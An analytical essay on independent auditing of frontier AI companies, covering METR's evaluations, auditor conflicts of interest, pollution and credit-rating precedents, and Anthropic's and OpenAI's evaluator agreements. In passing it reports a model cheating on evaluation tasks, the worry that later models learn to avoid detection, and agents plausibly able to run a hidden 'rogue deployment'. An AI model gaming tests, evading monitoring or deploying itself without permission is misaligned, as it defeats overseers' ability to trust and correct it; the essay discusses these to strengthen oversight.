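The figure of 0.03% of traffic is misleading for an outside tester. It averages over everyone who uses the model, while someone measuring whether AI can speed up AI research might send mostly affected requests. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 40 of them on building language models, and the model can solve 70% of each kind. If the filter, which is meant to limit the model's ability at AI research, cuts the model's success rate on those 40 tasks to 30%, the total score falls to 54%. The tester would see plausible but poor answers and conclude that the model was weak at AI research.

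The quick reversal means the filter probably affected few published results. Anthropic had also disclosed that the filter existed, so a careful evaluator could have allowed for it in general terms, but could not have told which answers it had weakened.

### What evaluators can do

Reading transcripts is the basic defence, and without it METR would have credited GPT-5.6 Sol with hundreds of hours. METR searches about 1,000 runs with language models and keywords, checks some by hand, and has several people review anything suspicious. The evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. OpenAI also let METR see the model's raw reasoning, which makes shortcuts easier to spot. But reviewers can catch only what is visible. The model misbehaved openly, which gave METR some comfort because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR says it might worry more about a later model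 that seemed much better behaved, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

Reporting results under several scoring rules takes almost no extra work once the review is done. With only the 11.3-hour figure, readers would not have known how much the result depended on one scoring decision. The evaluator should still name a main rule before seeing the results, or a developer can quote whichever number it likes. It would also help to publish the share of runs with cheating and the number of tasks lost when those runs are removed.

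Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues (2025) proposed having the tested model rewrite the final reply in a real user's conversation. When Li and colleagues tried this, traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. They suggest starting from conversations with models in the same family as the tested one, but outsiders may find these hard to get, particularly before a release.

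Realistic work is also harder to mark. METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that models reach 80% success only on real tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The comparison is rough, because he adjusted OpenAI's figure himself and the companies chose what to publish, but the gap is large enough to matter.

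Evaluators can measure the effect of safeguards more directly if they have access to an unfiltered model. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one. Testing both would show how much the safeguards change the score, though the evaluator still has to trust that the two versions are otherwise the same. The final version's score is useful to customers, who want to know what the released product will do for them. Someone assessing risk needs the railfree score, because it indicates what a user could do after getting around the safeguards.

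Evaluators who can only use the public model need to know which safeguards are active and when one has changed an answer. A notice on each affected answer would let them report those tasks separately. Developers may object that notices also help people probe the safeguards for weaknesses. Developers could avoid this by giving approved evaluators a private record of each changed answer, but independent researchers without approval still couldn't tell a weak model from a restricted one.

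## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An evaluator who wants an unfiltered model, or a record of when its safeguards changed an answer, has to ask the developer, who also decides whether to invite that evaluator back. In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement called "auditee pays". Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of.

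### When softening a report pays

Suppose an auditor finds something embarrassing to a client and expects to lose that client by publishing it. If the auditor softens the report, it keeps a fee worth 1. If someone later exposes the softening, other clients leave and the auditor loses future business worth 5. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 0.5, so the auditor gains 0.5 by softening. With a 30% chance, the expected loss is 1.5, so the auditor does better financially by reporting honestly. The break-even chance is 20%, which is the fee divided by the business at risk.

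Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately, but Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate can be biased without realising it. An auditor can give the company the benefit of the doubt on many small judgements without lying.

Having few auditors and few clients in a market can both strengthen and weaken an auditor's incentive to be honest. A company with few other auditors to turn to may keep an honest one, so the auditor is less likely to lose the client by reporting honestly. But an auditor with few other clients has less business to lose if someone exposes a lenient report.

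| Situation | Expected fee lost by honesty | Business lost if exposed | Honesty pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Even chance that the company keeps an honest auditor | 0.5 | 5 | 10% |
| Other clients are worth only 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Both | 0.5 | 2 | 25% |

METR and the frontier AI companies it assesses depend on each other. METR's *Updates* lists ten assessments from October 2025 to early November 2026 that each covered one company's models, reports or monitoring. Seven concerned Anthropic and three concerned OpenAI. Losing either company would take away much of METR's work, but neither could easily find another evaluator as well known. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in concentrated markets care more about their reputations, though they add that recent American history suggests this concern is not enough without a regulator.

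The chance that a lenient auditor will be found out may matter most. Showing that an AI safety report was too favorable usually takes a leak, a serious incident or another team with the same access.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit, in which an auditor measured emissions in three seasons. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences, but the regulator did little to check the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

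The study covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they picked each plant's auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the auditor found. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

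Near the end, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, which showed how inaccurate the audits there were. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59%. Auditors had reported 73% of plants just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), while the colleges found 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

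The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but some remained. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit for particles, while the colleges found 14%. In 2010 fifteen audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest people signing up for the new system.

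About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the researchers belong, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also accounted for much of the effect, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

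The improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest audits put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of punishment. Gujarat's regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. But when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers doubt that higher pay would have helped without the repeat checks, since auditors could have kept the extra money and changed nothing.

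Random assignment and pooled fees removed most of the reward for softening, and repeat checks raised the chance of exposure. If each visit has a 20% chance of a repeat, there is a 67% chance that the colleges will repeat at least one of an auditor's five falsified visits.

3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and implemented them in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price. A company can therefore pay for its audit without choosing the auditor. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might begin to collude with the auditors.

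### Credit ratings paid for by borrowers

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until 1974, Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its competitor Moody's already did.

In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but the difference disappeared once issuers paid instead. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or had weaker credit. If S&P had simply improved its method, the increase would probably not have been so closely tied to that conflict.

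*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* offers a more favourable explanation. After the change, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default than those paid by investors, and their more optimistic ratings went with higher profits later. A contract with the issuer may have given the agency private information that investors could not provide. An agency may learn more from paying clients and still be too generous to the most valuable ones. A rule banning every tie between an AI company and its auditor could therefore also deprive the auditor of useful evidence.

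Evidence from later credit ratings makes it hard to dismiss the idea that agencies are generous to the companies that pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared one agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Choosing among auditors can distort the published result even if every auditor is honest. If a company asks three equally good auditors for draft opinions and publishes only the most favourable, the published result will be too favourable by 0.85 standard errors on average. Selective disclosure inflates Arena scores in the same way. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which rating agencies would charge up front, so an issuer could no longer avoid paying for an opinion it disliked. Brundage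 and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for AI audits, partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable opinions.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Gujarat's auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants with standard equipment, so a second team could repeat their work and a formula could score the difference between the two results. AI evaluators have no comparable standard measurement. METR's own estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated cheating. If one evaluator had published 11 hours and another 71, the difference would not have shown that either had softened its report. Paying evaluators to agree could also discourage good ones from looking for new problems.

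Bond ratings are easier to check than AI risk estimates, because companies default often enough to show which agency predicted better. An estimate of catastrophic AI risk may never be tested this way.

Random assignment also works best with many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the second year of the experiment, but many frontier AI evaluators are specialists. Apollo Research mostly studies deception by AI models and SecureBio studies biological risks, so a lottery that sent SecureBio to look for deception would waste scarce expertise. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year in such cases.

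The regulator in Gujarat could act on bad audit results. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits had their electricity or water cut off at least once. If an AI company faces no credible penalty, an honest audit may inform the public but give the company little reason to change.

The conflict of interest also takes a different form in AI, because several leading evaluators accept no fee from the companies.

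### Who pays AI evaluators now

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. Philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund most of the organisations that do this work, apart from government institutes.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. It received about $17 million through a group of philanthropic donors, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to models and computing credits for research. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, called it "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and listed free model access as an example. She also wrote that METR was open to donations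 from AI company employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

Refusing fees removes only part of an auditor's incentive to be lenient. METR could replace computing credits with donors' money, but it cannot get access to an unreleased model from a company that has stopped cooperating. In the earlier calculation, next year's access then takes the place of the fee.

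METR has nevertheless published conclusions that the companies it assesses would not have chosen. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assessed internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Covering four companies at once may make such a finding easier to publish, since no single company has to take all the blame.

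Donors can influence evaluators too. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists more than $34 million from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. A donor worried about AI may be more willing to fund alarming results than reassuring ones. Publishing donors' names and the sums they gave, as Epoch does, at least lets readers take that possibility into account.

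Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Brundage and colleagues say the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has substantially less. These institutes need no money from AI companies, but they mostly rely on developers' agreement to test unreleased models, and a government may not want to embarrass a company it hopes will invest.

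Commercial firms rely on investors, as Vals AI does, or on customers. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which is the simplest form of the auditee-pays model. A developer could also offer an evaluator far more than a fee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. In November, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its four outside assessors. Mowshowitz leaves readers to judge Goodfire's motives, and writes that its assignment looks much like contract work. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings. If an auditor's owners might one day sell to the auditee, they have a financial interest that a ban on fees would not remove. A ban on acquisitions for some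 years after an audit would address it more directly.

Individual evaluators may also hope for a job at the company they assess. Barnes wrote that AI companies' pay was rising so fast that METR's recruiting depended partly on its fundraising. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction, but in such a small field, each one would sideline someone who is hard to replace. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that embedding auditors among the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

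### What the laws and pledges require

New laws and pledges are increasing the demand for auditors, but they differ in how far they bind companies.

| Measure | Status | What it provides for |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in July 2026 | Auditors check whether companies keep their own promises |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Standards for independent verification organisations |
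| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | A register of evaluators |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Independent external evaluations, if the company can find qualified assessors |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |

A standard can exclude auditors with conflicts of interest, and a register can help outsiders find out who does the audits. But the company still chooses its auditor unless someone else assigns one. In late November, it was still undecided who would pay.

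The EU code gives companies a reason to sign, because those that comply are presumed to meet the EU's AI Act as well. But the code requires outside evaluation only if the company can find a qualified assessor, so companies could use a shortage of assessors as an excuse to skip it. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Meta signed the White House Accord, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). No court can enforce the agreement, so a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation and the government's displeasure.

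Some chief executives have promised more than the Accord requires. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors it had chosen itself, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because the assessors do not have employee-level access.

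The pilot shows how quickly such promises can use up the supply of evaluators. Apollo is sending six people for four months. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that it had 15 to 20 staff. Unless it has grown a lot since then, about a third of its staff will be working on one client.

### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay, including regulator-run pools, industry levies and payment by insurers or large customers. They recommend more research but no particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Their caution is credible because several of them work for evaluators and at least one for an AI insurance company, which could gain from more auditing.

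A levy need not be large. If AI companies with combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid 0.1% of it into a pool, they would raise $100 million a year, compared with the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months. Deciding who spends the money is harder. If the industry runs the pool, auditors may still try to please its members. If each company can choose any auditor the pool will pay for, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient.

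Letting a regulator assign auditors would remove that reward. The regulator could match specialists to companies and randomly select a second team to repeat part of the work. Developers would have to give people they had not chosen access to some of their most valuable secrets, so they would probably demand strict security checks and a right to object. That right would need limits, because a company that could keep rejecting auditors would in effect choose its own.

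### An overseer of auditors

After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of American public companies under a private nonprofit overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the US markets regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but the Act did not require it.

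Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Such a body could work even if companies kept paying their auditors, because it could make exposure more likely. In the original example, raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 30% is enough to make honesty the better choice.

The overseer would need experts from the same small pool as the auditors, and enough access to repeat an auditor's work. Banning an auditor, its strongest penalty, could also be difficult. If only four organisations can do the work, a ban leaves companies with three, and the auditors know that the overseer will hesitate. Fines and published criticism of individual audits would be easier to use.

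### Insurers

An insurer that covers an AI company's losses could lose money if an audit is too lenient, so Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural employers of auditors. But a premium is itself a third-party estimate of risk, and for AI disasters it would be based on very few recorded losses.

Suppose five companies have each operated for ten years without a catastrophic claim. If the true risk were 6% per company per year, a clean record over 50 company-years would still happen about one time in 20. If the risk were 0.1%, it would happen about 95% of the time. With a claim of $10 billion, the expected annual loss per company is $600 million in the first case and $10 million in the second. The insurer could not choose a premium within that range from the record alone, so it would have to rely on auditors and forecasters, whose estimates the premium was supposed to improve.

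Insurers also limit what they will pay. An insurer that covers at most $500 million loses no more if the damage reaches $50 billion, so it has little reason to pay for evidence about the largest disasters. Insurance works better for smaller, more frequent losses, such as stolen customer data or faulty advice, because claims would soon show which auditors had been too lenient.

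## What auditors may see and what they may publish

Even an auditor with neutral funding can judge only what the company shows it, and the public has to rely on what the company lets the auditor publish. AI companies and evaluators negotiated over access and publication in the autumn of 2026. The resulting agreements give outsiders more access than before, but readers still have to trust much that they cannot check.

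### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that auditors can tell readers how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At higher levels, auditors examine more and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What it takes on trust | What it can rule out | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
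| AAL-1 | Mainly one system | Most of what the company provides | Faults that show up in tests of that system | Yes, the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | Claims that conflict with the company's own records | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Little | Most mistakes and omissions, but not serious deception | No |
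| AAL-4 | The same range, with checks strong enough to expose deception | Very little | Serious deception by the company | No |

The entries on what the lower three levels can rule out are inferences from the access that each involves.

Suppose a company claims that a filter stops its model from helping people make biological weapons. An AAL-1 auditor might attack the filter for a few weeks and report how often it failed, while taking the company's word that customers get the same filter. An AAL-2 auditor could also read internal incident reports and question engineers, and would probably notice if the records contradicted the claim. But if the engineers had agreed to keep an incident out of the records, that auditor could easily miss it.

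Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for every frontier developer. They want companies to start piloting AAL-3 and later AAL-4, because nobody yet has the technical or organisational means to do either properly.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, not only the models it sells. A model can cause harm inside the company before it is released, or even if it never is, so an auditor who tests only public products may misjudge the company's overall risk.

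### Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

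Anthropic published its terms a week later. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators get | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Anything except required redactions, which they can challenge in public |
| 3 | Access similar to an employee's | Much the same as tier 2 |

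SecureBio is in the first tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. METR is in the third, and six of its employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

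According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic excludes architecture from what it shares because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter. They could matter if, for example, a new design did more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read, because an evaluator would need to know that before trusting conclusions drawn from the model's written reasoning.

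The six also work separately from the rest of METR. Even colleagues with other projects at Anthropic cannot see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents METR from asking most of its own experts to check a difficult judgement.

### METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's best-known finding about Anthropic comes from a separate project, which began before the embedded team arrived and gave the company wider rights to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

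Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on training, computing power, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. For instance, if a company's score rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, progress would be 1.9 times as fast. It combined this measurement with its interviews and other internal evidence to reach an overall judgement.

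| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Index, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed can also move the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

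The result also depends on the earlier period. If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025 and its normal pace was 13 points a year, a rise of 19 points would be an acceleration of only about 1.5 times. METR considered a slow spell possible. It also gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

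METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and the pace would have been about 1.2 without it. Factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest cause of the speedup, and the company's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

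In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight. A researcher can set up ten experiments in an afternoon but then wait weeks for the computers to run them, and all ten may fail. The polls also took little effort to answer, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the study thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's disclosure of this disagreement is useful because the study had only two and a half people's worth of work, and in such a small group one person changing their mind could alter the strength of the majority. The restriction to well-specified tasks also matters. Benchmarks measure work that a program or an answer key can grade, so a doubling on the index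 need not mean that open-ended research is going twice as fast.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Readers cannot assess the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

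### What Anthropic said about a factor of two

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

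The two versions are consistent, because a company whose best estimate is just under two can truthfully say that it has probably not reached two. But the public sentence does not show how close the estimate was to two or how uncertain Anthropic was, and a reader could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

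This affected a safety judgement as well as the wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

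METR found the difference between the two versions because Anthropic let it read both and publish a comparison, so Anthropic also deserves some credit for the correction. Leaderboards, prediction markets and tests of Anthropic's released models would not have revealed the difference.

### What a reader can check in a redacted report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's study. It did not remove the main conclusions, but METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the study's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

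METR concluded that the study did not achieve "transparency on evidence". Much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way, and METR acknowledged that they must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

When the evidence is hidden, how much a METR report should change a reader's mind depends entirely on how reliable the reader thinks METR is. Suppose a reader initially sees a 50% chance that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, and believes METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 30% of the time if it had not. If METR reports a doubling, the reader should raise the chance to about 73%. A reader who trusts METR less, and thinks the figures are 60% and 40%, should raise it only to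 60%.

Readers can still collect the published scores of Anthropic's released models and calculate the trend themselves. They can also see how much METR's estimate varies under different assumptions, and compare it with Anthropic's own figure of 1.7 in the safety document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher partly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that these models matter a great deal. Someone looking only at public models could conclude that Anthropic had made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old pace. Nobody outside can rerun the tests on the unreleased models, so readers can check the older part of the trend much better than the recent part.

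METR had not run its own tests on the unreleased models either. It neither asked for nor received access to them, and worked from records and interviews. It got more access to internal information than it had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, this looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, because METR used extensive internal information to judge a claim about the whole company. METR could not have ruled out a determined attempt to mislead it.

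Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and might help other developers go faster, which could worsen the risks METR was worried about. "I think we made the right call," he wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), though he said Anthropic was still weighing the drawbacks. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

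His argument is serious. If a particular training method caused the acceleration, every competitor could learn it from a detailed report. But a company could also use this argument to withhold almost any useful evidence about AI research, including embarrassing evidence, and outsiders cannot tell when it is doing so. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it strong commercial reasons to protect its methods and be careful what it said about its progress.

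Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and a redacted version to the public. A regulator could then object if the redactions changed the meaning. Independent researchers still could not check the conclusion, but someone besides the company and its evaluator would have seen the evidence.

The narrower redaction rights in METR's newer agreement might also help, but how much depends on which categories of information they cover. If one category includes anything that could speed up a competitor, Anthropic could make nearly all the same redactions again.

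### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI calls its November agreements with four assessors a first phase. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* covers all four assignments.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Announced length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Two reports, with redactions for confidentiality |
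| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to help with monitoring and debugging | Not given | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and later a monitoring system | Not given | Public reporting expected |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Not given | Public reporting expected |

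METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, sample the model at different stages, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. But a problem in a different run would be outside its assignment.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its staff will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. They will see selected models, training data, evaluation results and records of flagged behaviour. OpenAI can restrict access for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

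OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction limits what readers can judge. METR could do something similar in its study of Anthropic, so readers could again get a firm conclusion with little of the evidence for it.

Apollo also needs more than an employee's word to publish a claim. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called attestation, or if the assessor can verify it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

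This rule is sensible because an engineer can be mistaken, and a company should have a chance to correct errors before they are published. But the worst problems may be the ones with no logs. Apollo could then tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something important, but readers would not know whether it was a minor confusion or a serious failure.

### The dispute over access to employees

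Mowshowitz and others argue that the agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors have very narrow assignments and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees properly. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, which would show what staff tell each other about a problem. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her describing an "employee" who may discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

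OpenAI keeps a list of employees who can talk to Apollo. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Anthropic's employees can share any information outside the excluded categories with METR's embedded team, as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and focused on the tools and models that matter most for the claims under review.

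Both accounts can be accurate. Apollo may have excellent access for answering its four questions and still know much less about OpenAI than an ordinary employee. But Altman promised the broader kind of access. The difference matters most for problems nobody thought to include in the assignment, which are also the ones a casual conversation is most likely to reveal.

These restrictions look more worrying after the disputed dismissals of three OpenAI employees. Two of them blame their dismissals on how they communicated with outside evaluators. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, and a company can have good reasons to discipline someone for sharing trade secrets. It would be much more serious if the company had punished people for telling an evaluator about a safety problem.

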